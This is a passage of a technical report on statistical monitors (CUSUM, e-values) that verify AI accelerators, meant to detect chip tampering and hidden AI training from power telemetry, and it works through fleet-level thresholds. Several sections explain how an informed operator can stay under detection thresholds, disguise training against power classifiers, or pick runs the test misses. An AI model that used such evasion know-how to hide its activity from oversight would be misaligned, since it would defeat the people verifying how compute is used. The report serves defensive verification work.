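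If an operator adds a small load to each of 10,000 chips, the Avenhaus–Jaech result suggests adding up the whole fleet's readings. Independent baseline errors of 1 watt per chip shrink to 0.01 watts in the fleet's average, so an added draw of a few hundredths of a watt per chip would be detectable. The average can't identify which chips were altered, and averaging doesn't reduce errors that the chips share. For example, a temperature model that is wrong by 0.2 watts on every chip raises the smallest detectable draw to about 0.7 watts per chip.

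Because mass is conserved, a plutonium inspector knows that the true material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. No comparable law fixes how much power a chip should use for a task, so the verifier has to learn it from a recording. The closest thing to a material balance is the difference between the probe's power reading and the chip's own. That difference can reveal only false readings, because an alteration that draws extra power raises both.

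The other is that a diverter needs a certain total. Someone who wants 8 kg of plutonium can take it slowly, which makes the loss harder for an inspector to detect. Undeclared work is similar, because an operator who needs a certain number of operations can spread them over months and many chips. But much tampering is different. An operator who opens an enclosure to steal a key needs to succeed only once and can't do it gradually. The theorem's worst case therefore matters more for undeclared work and small, steady falsification of readings than for a single physical attack, where early detection is more important than a high chance of detection by the end of the year.

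Avenhaus and colleagues also assumed that the operator reports honest measurements. In practice, inspectors check the reports by measuring randomly chosen items themselves. A chip verifier could similarly fit probes to a random sample of chips without warning. If the operator understates power by a few watts on every chip, the average difference between the probe readings and the operator's reports would reveal it sooner than any single comparison. But an operator who can tell which chips carry probes could report honestly on those and falsify the rest.

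## What industrial monitoring learned about faults and informed opponents

Factories have used tests that accumulate evidence over time since the 1950s, usually to find worn tools, bad batches and mistakes. More recently, engineers have used the same tests to detect attackers who falsify sensor readings in chemical and water plants. The work on attackers is useful to a chip verifier because it shows how much an opponent who knows the test can hide from it.

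### Control charts in the factory

Quality engineers first bring a process under control and record its average and standard deviation (σ). They then monitor new readings against that record. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* monitors with a pair of CUSUMs, one for rises and one for falls, at the common setting of k = 0.5 and h = 5. The table compares the average number of readings the pair takes to raise an alarm with the average for a chart that checks each reading separately against 3σ limits.

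| Shift | Single-reading chart | CUSUM | CUSUM started at h/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The single-reading chart is faster than the ordinary CUSUM only for shifts of about 3σ or more, so factories often run both. Lucas and Saccucci (1990) found in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* that a weighted average has much the same advantage over single readings as the CUSUM. With one false alarm per 500 readings, the weighted average detected a 1σ shift after 10.9 readings on average, compared with 54.6 for single readings. *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* notes that most such comparisons assume the engineer knows the baseline exactly.

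A false alarm every 465 readings may suit a factory where someone can check the machine in a few minutes. With hourly readings from 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce over 500 false alarms a day.

Taking more readings does not always help. Lucas and Saccucci note that many chemical processes vary both between sampling times and among samples taken together. Taking more samples at the same time averages out only the second kind of variation. Similarly, if a chip's baseline is recorded on a single day, more readings from that day will not average out variation between days.

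### Restarts, drift and the search for causes

After an alarm, the last reading at which S was zero gives an estimated date for the change. The textbook estimates the size of the shift as k + S/N, in units of σ, where N is the number of readings since that zero. In its worked example, σ is 5, the average rises from 50 to about 56.6 at the eighth reading, and the alarm comes at the twelfth. The estimated rise is 5.2 instead of 6.6. S had stayed slightly above zero since the second reading, so the estimated date is six readings too early. An inspector should therefore search the access logs for some time before and after the estimated date.

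Automated factories often use the estimate to adjust the machine back to its target. A chip verifier who used it to adjust the baseline would hide the alteration, as a self-updating baseline does.

James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed the restart at h/2 for use after repairs that may have failed. As the table shows, it cuts the time to detect a remaining 1σ shift by about 40% and makes false alarms only 8% more frequent. In *A CUSUM-Based Approach for Condition Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbines*, the CUSUM restarts only once the machine is running normally. A verifier who did this would need another way to watch the chip until the restart.

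Gradual wear is harder to handle. *Wind Turbine Gearbox Failure Detection Through Cumulative Sum* (2022) used two years of data from five turbines to look for early signs of gearbox failure. It combined 81 measurements into one anomaly score. This score has no obvious normal level to subtract, so its running sum rarely returns to zero and eventually crosses any threshold. The paper therefore added up scores only within a limited window. The method gave useful warning of failures, but the data contained only four gearbox failures, two of them in the test period. In a follow-up on gearbox and generator failures, the Wind Energy Institute of Canada (WEICan, 2025) reports that the redesigned sum outperformed an ordinary CUSUM. For a chip verifier, a limited window would also discard evidence of tampering that builds up too slowly to fit within it.

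### Finding tiny slowdowns at Meta

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta, which runs millions of servers, monitors about 800,000 series of readings for small, lasting slowdowns caused by software changes. One of Meta's platforms has about 800 slowdowns a year, and the median one raises processor use by 0.048%. About a tenth raise it by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together these would waste around 4,000 servers if nobody found them.

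To find the smallest slowdowns on its main platform, FBDetect compares four hours of readings with the previous ten days, then checks the next six hours to see whether the change lasts. Like a CUSUM, it has to separate a small shift from noise and harmless changes. Yoon and colleagues found that 99.7% of the changes reported by a standard change-detection algorithm would be false positives. Most came from server failures, maintenance and surges in load, which cause real but temporary changes in the readings, lasting from seconds to hours. FBDetect removes daily and weekly patterns, discards changes that reverse by themselves, and groups alarms that probably share a cause. It then searches the record of recent software changes for that cause.

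Meta made small slowdowns detectable mainly by reducing noise. It measures each subroutine, a small piece of a program, separately, so a slowdown of 0.005% of total processor use appears as a 5% change in a subroutine that accounts for 0.1% of the total. Together with its other measures, this cut the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so Meta needs hours or days of data instead of weeks to years. However, 34% of the apparent slowdowns in subroutines were only code that programmers had moved between subroutines. Meta filters these out by checking whether the larger unit of code has also slowed.

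A chip verifier could likewise measure each supply line separately and use the total to check for load that has only moved between lines. Other parts of Meta's method are less suited to detecting tampering. Discarding changes that reverse by themselves would discard evidence of temporary tampering, and a log of software changes won't list a physical alteration. Meta's programmers also have no reason to make a slowdown look like noise, unlike someone tampering with a chip.

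### An attacker who knows the test

Industrial control systems face opponents who hide. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, reprogrammed industrial controllers and altered the data passing to and from them without the plant's staff noticing. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) argued that attackers can hide their software but must still change the physical process to do damage. Cárdenas and colleagues used a model of the plant to predict each sensor's reading from the commands sent to the valves, and ran a CUSUM on the difference between the prediction and the reading.

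One test of the CUSUM used a simulated chemical reactor that runs at about 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. Without a detector, false pressure readings could push the reactor past the limit in about 20 hours. The CUSUM caught simple falsification within a couple of hours and raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of 40 hours each. Those 40,000 hours show, at 95% confidence, only that false alarms occur less than about once every 18 months. Real plants also have disturbances that a simulation leaves out.

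Cárdenas and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the commands, the reference values and the thresholds, and who kept every sum below its threshold for 20 hours. This attacker went undetected, but staying below the thresholds limited the false readings so much that the pressure never reached 3,000 kilopascals, even when the attacker controlled all three monitored sensors. The reactor was slow to respond, and by the time it did, an attacker who had started with large changes had little room left under the thresholds.

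### How much the CUSUM allows

The same reasoning limits what an operator can hide from a power monitor. Suppose the verifier has an honest probe and a correct baseline, but the operator can control the chip's power so exactly that every residual takes whatever value the operator chooses. The CUSUM updates S to max(0, S + x − k), so the new S is never less than the old S plus x − k. Starting from zero, after n readings

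S ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − nk

The operator avoids an alarm only by keeping S below h, so

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ < nk + h

The right-hand side is the operator's allowance, the most that the residuals can add up to without an alarm. Over a year of 8,760 hourly readings, with k = 0.25 and h = 22, the allowance is (2,190 + 22)σ, or about 2,200σ. A single-reading limit of 4.73σ, which has the same false-alarm rate, allows 4.73σ every hour, or about 41,000σ a year. If σ is 10 watts, the operator can hide 22 kilowatt-hours a year from the CUSUM, an average of 2.5 watts, and 414 kilowatt-hours from the single-reading limit, an average of 47 watts.

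Cárdenas and colleagues obtained the same formula for an attacker who adds a constant bias to a sensor. Their CUSUM sums the absolute values of the residuals, so k has to exceed the average absolute residual on an untouched system. For normally distributed noise that average is 0.8σ, which gives a yearly allowance of over 7,000σ. Separate sums for rises and falls therefore allow a smaller lasting change in one direction.

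The best k depends on how long the operator needs. The table gives the allowance for hourly readings, with each test set to one false alarm per chip per 100 years.

| Period | Single-reading limit | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5σ | 12σ | 22σ | 83σ |
| One day | 114σ | 24σ | 28σ | 84σ |
| 30 days | 3,400σ | 370σ | 200σ | 120σ |
| One year | 41,400σ | 4,390σ | 2,210σ | 520σ |

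If the verifier runs all four tests, the operator has to stay within the smallest allowance in each row. Splitting the false-alarm rate equally among the tests raises each threshold by less than a fifth.

The verifier has to keep k larger than any error in the baseline. If the baseline may be 0.1σ too low, a CUSUM with k = 0.05 will soon raise a false alarm on an untouched chip, but setting k just above 0.1 lets an operator hide at least 880σ a year. This hidden total, nk, grows in proportion to time, so longer monitoring does not reduce the average amount an operator can hide. A constant calibration error has the same effect in a plutonium plant, where a diverter can spread a loss evenly over the year.

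A real operator would have less control than the formula assumes, because some of the noise comes from the probe or from workloads that change unpredictably. An operator who adds a constant load has to allow for this noise. With k = 0.25 and h = 22, adding 0.05σ to every reading gives a yearly total of 440σ and about a 6% chance of an alarm that year. Adding 0.1σ doubles the total but raises the chance to about 31%. Adding 0.25σ would trigger an alarm after about three weeks on average, although the formula implies that the operator could add that much all year without one.

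### Measurements on water systems

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) used this idea to compare detectors in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. Detectors are usually measured by the share of attacks they catch, but this is always zero against an attacker who adapts to every threshold. They proposed measuring how far such an attacker can push the system in a given time, and plotting this against the average time between false alarms. Most earlier detectors in their survey judged each reading separately.

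Researchers tried both a single-reading test and a CUSUM on a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker made a tank's level sensor under-report the water level, so the tank kept filling after it should have stopped. The tank would overflow only if the error reached 0.3 metres. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the single-reading test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A CUSUM set to one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any overflow. That false alarm rate may be tolerable for one tank with an operator nearby, but not for a fleet of chips.

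Another attack made the water more acidic, which damages the equipment below pH 5. No detector could prevent this indefinitely. With a simple linear model of the plant, an undetected attacker needed less than three minutes to reach pH 5. With the most detailed model, the attacker needed more than five. Better prediction therefore reduced the damage per minute, but the plant's staff would still have had to intervene by other means.

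Urbina and colleagues also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large American water utility with over 100 controllers. They could not attack a working utility, so they calculated what an undetected attacker could have done to the recorded signals. The CUSUM again allowed less manipulation than the single-reading test, and raising its threshold made little difference.

This is because the threshold h is a small part of the allowance, nk + h, over a long period. If the chip verifier accepted a false alarm every 200 readings instead of every 876,000, h would fall from 22 to 5.6, but the yearly allowance would fall only from 2,212σ to 2,196σ. The same change would cut the allowance under the single-reading limit from 41,400σ to 22,600σ. With a CUSUM, the verifier can make false alarms very rare without much increasing a patient operator's allowance.

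### When the limit is tight enough

The formula limits the change in the readings, but how much harm that change can do depends on the system. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) collects mathematical bounds on how far an attacker can move a plant from its normal state while staying hidden from CUSUM detectors. Some plants correct themselves. In Urbina and colleagues' simulation of a power grid, one type of controller gradually cancelled the effect of a hidden attack on the equipment, but not the effect of false sensor readings, because it relied on those readings. In other systems the effect accumulates, like water in a tank. The benefit to an operator from undeclared work or from a device that leaks data accumulates in the same way.

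An added device that needs a continuous 5 watts could run for only about half the year on the CUSUM's yearly allowance of 22 kilowatt-hours, and only if the operator could control the residuals exactly. The single-reading limit would allow the device to run all year.

The limit restricts undeclared work, but an operator can still hide a lot of it across a fleet. At 700 watts, 22 kilowatt-hours a year is enough to run each chip for about 32 hours. Across 10,000 chips, this equals 36 chips working full time, compared with about 680 under the single-reading limit. The operator can also hide additional work in the uncertainty about how much energy declared work uses, and that amount can be much larger.

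The limit does little against someone who needs to tamper only briefly. An operator can use up to 22σ, or 220 watt-hours in this example, before the CUSUM reaches its threshold. Opening an enclosure to steal a key might use far less energy, or none. Detecting this requires enclosure sensors with limits on single readings.

There is no useful limit if the operator can write the readings. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and valve can report normal operation while moving the plant to any state. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) studies attackers who change the plant's commands and remove the visible effect from the sensor data. In its simulations, the CUSUM often missed these attacks. A detector called PASAD, which examines how each sensor's readings relate to its own earlier readings,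 did consistently better, even with noise and an imperfect model of the plant. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) also notes that one type of detector may catch an attack that is hidden from another. For chips, this is a reason to test how power readings relate to earlier ones as well as their average, although neither test would expose a perfect replay of genuine readings.

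### What random checks and extra sensors add

An operator has to know the current value of S to use the whole allowance. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes this as an advantage of the CUSUM, because control systems don't normally transmit that value. But an operator who sees the telemetry can calculate S, so a chip verifier benefits from a probe whose readings the operator cannot see.

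The unannounced 5-watt loads that test whether the monitor works also make it risky for an operator to keep S just below the threshold of 22. A test load will then trigger the alarm almost at once instead of after about 85 hours, and an alarm that early would be very unlikely on an untouched chip. If the operator noticed the extra load and cancelled it, the alarm the verifier expected would not come, which would also be suspicious.

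Random inspections work best when the operator needs to alter many chips. Suppose inspectors examine 5% of the fleet each month and can recognise the alteration. If the operator has altered 100 chips, the first month's sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. For a single altered chip, the chance is 5% in the first month and 46% over a year. The monitor limits how much the operator can gain from each altered chip, and inspections are likely to catch an operator who compensates by altering many more.

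An extra sensor can reduce the allowance in watts by making the first sensor's reading more predictable, which lowers σ. At the water utility, Urbina and colleagues predicted one signal from another that almost duplicated it. This reduced what an undetected attacker could do, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. In the chip example, the difference between the probe's reading and the chip's own power report might scatter by 2 watts instead of 10. An operator who falsified the chip's report could then hide at most 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year instead of 22.

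A sensor elsewhere in the system can also detect what the nearest one misses. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues modelled two connected stages of a water treatment plant together, so that sensors in the later stage could expose an attack on the earlier one. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a verifier could estimate its power from the flow and temperature of the coolant. An operator who ran a second supply cable around the power probe would then have to falsify the heat measurement too. Even if that measurement had a σ of 50 watts, the operator could hide only about 110 kilowatt-hours a year from a CUSUM on it. With the bypassed probe alone, there would be no limit.

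## What accumulation achieves in tests on AI workloads

Several studies published in 2026 test monitors on readings from real or simulated AI hardware. The monitors are meant to detect undeclared work, chiefly hidden training, on unaltered chips. This is easier than detecting tampering, because researchers can record as much training as they like and fit a monitor to the recordings, which they cannot yet do with tampering. Training a leading model also takes days to months, so even a slow test can detect it in time. Because the studies don't test altered chips, they can't show how small an alteration a monitor would detect. But they provide the first evidence of what happens when a verifier adds up readings from accelerators, particularly whether the errors in successive readings cancel or repeat.

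### Eighty-eight false flags a day

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a datacentre chip. Their classifier reads the nine NVML counters once a second and labels each 30-second window as training or not. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly on runs that were not in its training data. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training.

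A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. A GPU that never trains anything would therefore be falsely flagged about 88 times a day, and a fleet of 10,000 such GPUs about 880,000 times. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator can adjust the classifier's threshold, though fewer false flags would mean more missed training. Another option is to wait for several flags. If the errors in successive windows were independent, five false flags in a row would occur about once in 36 years on one GPU, or less than once a day across 10,000. Requiring five flags in a row would still catch 95% of training within two and a half minutes of its start. Kimpson's monitor used a similar rule of three flags in five windows.

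However, the errors are probably not independent. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. If each of the 24 five-second windows in two minutes were wrong independently 2% of the time, a majority of them would practically never be wrong. Yet at least half of the errors remained with the longer windows, as they would if the classifier mistook certain jobs for training throughout. The comparison is indirect, because the classifier analyses each longer window afresh instead of taking a vote among shorter ones. The runs also lasted less than three minutes on average, too short to show what happens over a day.

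### Evidence that grows and evidence that does not

Whether waiting helps depends on the average score per window, where the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio or an e-value. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) evaluates tests by the long-run value of this average, called the growth rate, in the worst case they have to cover. If the growth rate is positive, the total score eventually crosses any threshold, even when each window provides only weak evidence. If it is negative, the total tends to fall, so a violation that raises no alarm early will probably never raise one.

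For the hardest disguises in their study, Rahman and Tajdari let an evader examine the classifier's inner workings. A classifier that had not been trained on the resulting disguises detected 87% of one family and 43% of another. Even 43% is 14 times the false-positive rate of 3.06%. Suppose the classifier flags a random 43% of the windows in every job disguised the second way. Each flagged window then adds ln(0.43/0.0306) = 2.6 to the total, and each unflagged window subtracts 0.5. The total rises by 0.83 per window on average and reaches 6.9, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, after about eight windows, or four minutes.

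Now suppose the classifier flags every window in 43% of the jobs and almost none in the rest. In the jobs it misses, the total falls from the start, so the verifier catches no more of them after a month than after four minutes.

The same applies to false positives. If innocent jobs all had the same 3.06% rate, the total on an innocent GPU would fall by 0.43 per window on average. But if the false positives all came from 3% of innocent jobs, each of those jobs would raise a false alarm after three windows. About 300 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 would then be in alarm at any time.

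### Current probes and timing challenges

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy stayed above 92% at every sampling rate they tried, from the probe's full ten million samples a second down to about 38,000.

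They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained with only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but for the fourth, the 95% interval for the detection rate was 48–88%. If every recording had the same independent chance of detection, the 170 recordings of that disguise would give an interval about 14 points wide instead of 40. The classifier therefore seems to have detected disguised training nearly every time for some models and hardly ever for others. More recordings of a model whose training it hardly ever detected would add little evidence.

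Better measurement did improve detection. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks each recording for one brief, distinctive event, which the classifier had diluted by averaging over the full five seconds. Detection of the hardest disguise rose to at least 98%. The rule added no false flags on the 420 innocent recordings, but Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen its threshold to ensure this. Even without that choice, zero false flags in 420 recordings would be consistent with a true rate of 0.7%. With one recording every five seconds, a 0.7% rate would produce about 120 false flags per chip per day.

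Monfared and colleagues designed their timing challenges to work even when the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor its host computer. The memory test gives the clearest signal. On an H100, moving the test's 60 gigabytes of data to the host's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, so a single challenge is enough to detect the move.

The puzzles that test computing speed give weaker evidence. The GPU solves some of them by trial and error, so the solution time is random, with a standard deviation as large as its average. Suppose hidden work slows the solutions by 20%. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss, a fixed-size test would need about 870 puzzles, and an SPRT would need about 380 on average. Even then, the evidence would show only that the GPU is busy, and in Monfared and colleagues' experiments, the work that slowed the solutions was ordinary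 inference. They leave the choice of thresholds to future work and don't measure how often the method would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

### A day of simulated datacentre power

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson and colleagues, goes furthest in accumulating evidence. The verifier has a single meter on the power supply to a whole facility. During large training jobs, power draw rises and falls about once a second, because the chips all compute together, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. Serving a finished model to users also makes power draw fluctuate, but without a steady rhythm.

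Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated a facility's power draw. In the clean version, inference accounts for 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the other version, one large training run replaces the inference.

The detector, a tracker borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, divides each five-minute window into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds. It measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out in each stretch, then finds the path, one frequency per stretch, that stays strongest while changing frequency only slowly. The window's score is the average strength along this path, minus a penalty for changes in frequency. The score therefore already adds up weak evidence within a window, which helps because noise often makes a frequency stand out in one stretch but rarely in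 the next one too.

With the threshold set so that 1% of clean windows exceed it, the tracker caught at least 96% of windows with undisguised training, even when the rhythm wandered widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it wandered moderately. The tracker needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

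A 1% error rate still means about three false flags a day for each facility. To combine evidence across windows, Kimpson and colleagues turn each score into a conformal p-value, using 5,000 clean windows as the baseline, and then into the e-value 1/(2√p). They raise an alarm when the product of the e-values exceeds 1,000. For example, a window that scores higher than all 5,000 clean ones has p = 1/5,001 and an e-value of 35.4. If the next two windows have p-values of 0.1 and 0.5, their e-values are 1.58 and 0.71, and the product rises to 55.9 and then falls to 39.5. No e-value can exceed 35.4, so an alarm takes at least two windows, or ten minutes.

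If the windows are independent, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated clean days, the test raised three false alarms. Judging the same windows one at a time would have raised about 5,800.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried to hide the training. Most of their disguises barely affected the tracker, and only two hid more than a quarter of the windows. The table shows how the test performed on 200 day-long runs with each of those two disguises.

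| | Costlier disguise | Cheaper disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Single windows flagged | 45% | 27% |
| Runs flagged within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs flagged within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs flagged within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computation needed to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

Under the higher-overhead disguise, the test had flagged 95% of runs by the third hour. Accumulating evidence across windows let it eventually flag every run that used this disguise, even though the detector misses most individual windows.

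The last row gives the penalty in learning efficiency. Neither disguise slows the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a language model with 30 million parameters three times under each disguise. Tuning the training settings to suit the disguise with the smaller penalty reduced that penalty only from 93% to 81%. For comparison, the 28–69% loss of speed in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests would make training take 39–226% longer. The penalty might be quite different for a leading model, which is thousands of times larger.

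The test also benefited from starting when the training did. On a clean facility, the logarithm of the product falls by 0.19 per window on average, or 56 in a day. If undisguised training began after one clean day, the product would take at least 80 minutes just to return to its starting value. With a disguised run that adds 0.1 per window, this would take almost two days. An e-detector would avoid this delay, but with a guaranteed average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms per facility, its fastest alarm would take four windows instead of two.

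### Runs that longer watching would not catch

After a day, the test had failed to flag 13% of the runs under the lower-overhead disguise. For 25 of the 200 runs, the e-values do not grow on average, so the test would probably never flag those runs.

Each p-value p is converted to a factor of 1/(2√p), and the factors are multiplied together. The product therefore grows over a run only if the geometric mean of the run's p-values is below 1/4. On a clean facility the geometric mean is about 0.37. A disguised run can produce lower p-values than a clean facility and still make the product fall, as long as their geometric mean stays above 1/4.

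The share of windows flagged, 27% on average, also varied widely between runs. Under the less demanding disguise, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows in the hardest runs, and 2% or fewer in 15 of the 200 runs. Under the more demanding disguise, it flagged 8–20% of windows in the hardest runs, which was enough to detect them. An operator who knows the test could work out in advance which runs it would miss, so 87% is not the probability of catching such an operator.

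Evidence that doesn't grow under one test may grow under another. Suppose the tracker flags 2% of a run's windows, compared with 1% at a clean facility. A test designed for this difference would multiply its product by 2 for each flagged window and by 0.99 for each unflagged window. The product would reach 1,000 after about six days on average, which is shorter than a large training run.

Research on e-values supports looking for a better score. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) reports that e-values made from p-values are usually far from the best available, and gives an example in which they need about three times as much data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) simulates readings with a true shift of 0.3σ. By the formula for the average score, the score rises by 0.045 per reading if the test is set for a shift of 0.3σ, by 0.025 if it is set for 0.1σ, and not at all if it is set for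 0.6σ. In the simulations, the scores of tests that estimated the shift from the readings eventually grew as fast as the score of the test set to the true shift. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a score that adds up the evidence from every path instead of using only the best one. For the cheaper disguise, this raised the share of windows flagged from 28% to 36% in a new set of simulations, so most windows were still not flagged.

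No score can help if a clean facility's flag rate is uncertain by as much as the difference the verifier wants to detect. The six-day test works only if clean windows cross the limit 1% of the time. If an unusual but innocent facility might have a rate of 2%, the verifier can't distinguish it from the disguised run by counting flags. Kimpson and colleagues had the same problem because the energy used by each operation was uncertain.

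A CUSUM on a tampered chip is limited in the same two ways, by a reference value that is too large and by an uncertain baseline, and the verifier can correct only the reference value.

### False alarms that last for weeks

Evidence can also grow when nothing is wrong. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model but have a rhythm similar to training, including periodic inference requests, a repetitive non-AI program and the cycling of a power controller. They tested three more elaborate classifiers on these loads, each set to a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary inference. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training. If the verifier multiplied e-values from any of these classifiers, the product would reach 1,000 in less than half an hour on average. Accumulation removes errors that vary from window to window, but it makes a false alarm certain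 when the same harmless load runs all day.

Some of these loads matter less for a whole facility than for one chip. Kimpson and colleagues expect different chips' power controllers to cycle out of step, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the effect of synchronised training grows in proportion to that number. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' effect would be 100 times weaker relative to training than on a single chip. For the remaining loads, they suggest that each facility keep a list of known innocent rhythms, like the lists that gravitational-wave researchers keep for their instruments. But training with a listed rhythm would also escape detection.

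The rate of three false alarms in 2,000 clean days applies to real facilities only if they resemble the simulation. The training half of the simulation uses parameters from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against measured power, although the false-alarm rate depends on it. They also assume that nobody tampers with the meter, and they leave out equipment that operators may install to smooth a facility's power draw and protect the grid. Such equipment could remove the rhythm from the facility meter's readings altogether, and the verifier would then need another meter closer to the chips.

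Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a real facility's background might persist for weeks and cause false alarms in clusters. Suppose the background makes low p-values more common, so that 5% of clean windows cross the 1% limit. If it raises every p-value to the same power, the logarithm of the product increases by about 0.08 per window. The test then raises a false alarm after roughly eight hours, and another about eight hours after each reset, for as long as the background lasts. The hardest runs under the more demanding disguise crossed the limit in 8% of windows, so a verifier who doesn't know the facility's own clean rate could easily confuse such runs with clean ones affected by this background.

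The 5,000 clean windows do not protect against this. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains that conformal p-values are accurate on average across possible reference sets, but not for every individual set. With only 100 reference points, a false-positive rate that should be 10% can exceed 15%. With 5,000, a 1% rate is typically off by only 0.14 percentage points due to chance. But if all 5,000 windows come from a simulation or a different facility, having that many does not show that they suit the facility the verifier is monitoring.

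Kimpson and colleagues recommend using clean windows from the monitored facility itself. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) describes how to set the alarm threshold from such recordings without assuming that windows are independent. The verifier runs the test on many clean periods, records the product's highest value in each, and raises an alarm only if the product in the monitored period exceeds nearly all of these values. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day, this takes at least 999 clean days, or about 2.7 years at one facility. The clean days must also be interchangeable with the day being tested, and a background that lasts for weeks breaks this condition too. Pooling days from several facilities would be quicker, but a facility with an unusual background would still raise false alarms more often than the target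 rate.

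## Setting the threshold, testing the monitor and handling alarms

Most of the false-alarm rates and delays given so far are for a single chip. A verifier responsible for 10,000 accelerators has to choose settings for the whole fleet, check that the finished monitor works as intended, and decide how inspectors should respond to each alarm.

### A design for 10,000 accelerators

Suppose each accelerator has a trusted power probe and a witnessed baseline, and produces one score an hour. As before, σ is 10 watts. The verifier has to make three choices before calculating anything.

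The smallest shift that matters depends on what an operator could gain. If engineers judge that any useful added device would draw at least 5 watts, that shift is 0.5σ. The longest tolerable delay depends on how soon the device would do harm. For example, the verifier might want 95% of such alterations to raise an alarm within a week. The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on staffing. One false alarm per chip per 100 years gives about 100 a year for the fleet, or two a week, which inspectors have to handle on top of alarms from real faults.

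The reference value k is 0.25, half the smallest shift. Each chip needs one CUSUM to detect rises and one to detect falls. The two split the false-alarm budget equally, so each is allowed one false alarm per 200 years. Siegmund's run-length formula gives a threshold h of about 23.4 and an average detection delay of 90 hours, though the delay varies a good deal.

| Added power | Half of alterations detected within | 95% detected within |
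|---|---|---|
| 10 watts (1σ) | 31 hours | 46 hours |
| 5 watts (0.5σ) | 84 hours | 157 hours |
| 2.5 watts (0.25σ) | 19 days | 66 days |

For the 5-watt alteration, 157 hours is about six and a half days, so the design meets its deadline with a little to spare. Raising h to 25.4 would use up the spare time and cut false alarms to about 37 a year. The verifier can make this change later if real telemetry produces more false alarms than the formula predicts. The design is slow to detect a 2.5-watt alteration because the verifier decided that shifts so small didn't matter. If they do matter, the verifier can add a second CUSUM with a smaller k. Shoman notes that nuclear accountants sometimes do this, using one test for sudden losses and another for slow ones.

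American nuclear plants set their alarm thresholds to meet a required chance of detection instead of a chosen false-alarm rate. For the most sensitive material, the federal rules in the eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987) require a plant's test to have at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five kilograms (by a weighted measure) within three working days. Under these rules, the threshold is calculated from the required chance of detection and the test's standard deviation, so the false-alarm rate depends on how precise the measurements are.

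The verifier can also set a threshold by simulation. In an exercise for users of the MAPIT software, Shoman simulates 300 years of normal operation at a fuel plant and picks the threshold that 5% of those years exceed. This threshold catches 50–60% of simulated years with a sudden loss. With only 300 simulated years of normal operation, the true false-alarm probability could be from about 3% to 8%. A 5% chance of a false alarm per year is a common setting for a nuclear plant, but the same setting for each of 10,000 chips would mean about 500 false alarms a year.

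### Checking the false-alarm rate

The formula assumes independent, normally distributed noise, so the verifier should check the false-alarm rate on telemetry from untampered chips. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in E hours is exp(−rE), which falls to 5% when rE is about 3. If a trial of E hours produces no alarms, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/E.

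To confirm a rate of one false alarm per 876,000 hours, the verifier needs about 2.6 million chip-hours without an alarm. A fleet of 10,000 independent chips supplies that in 11 days.

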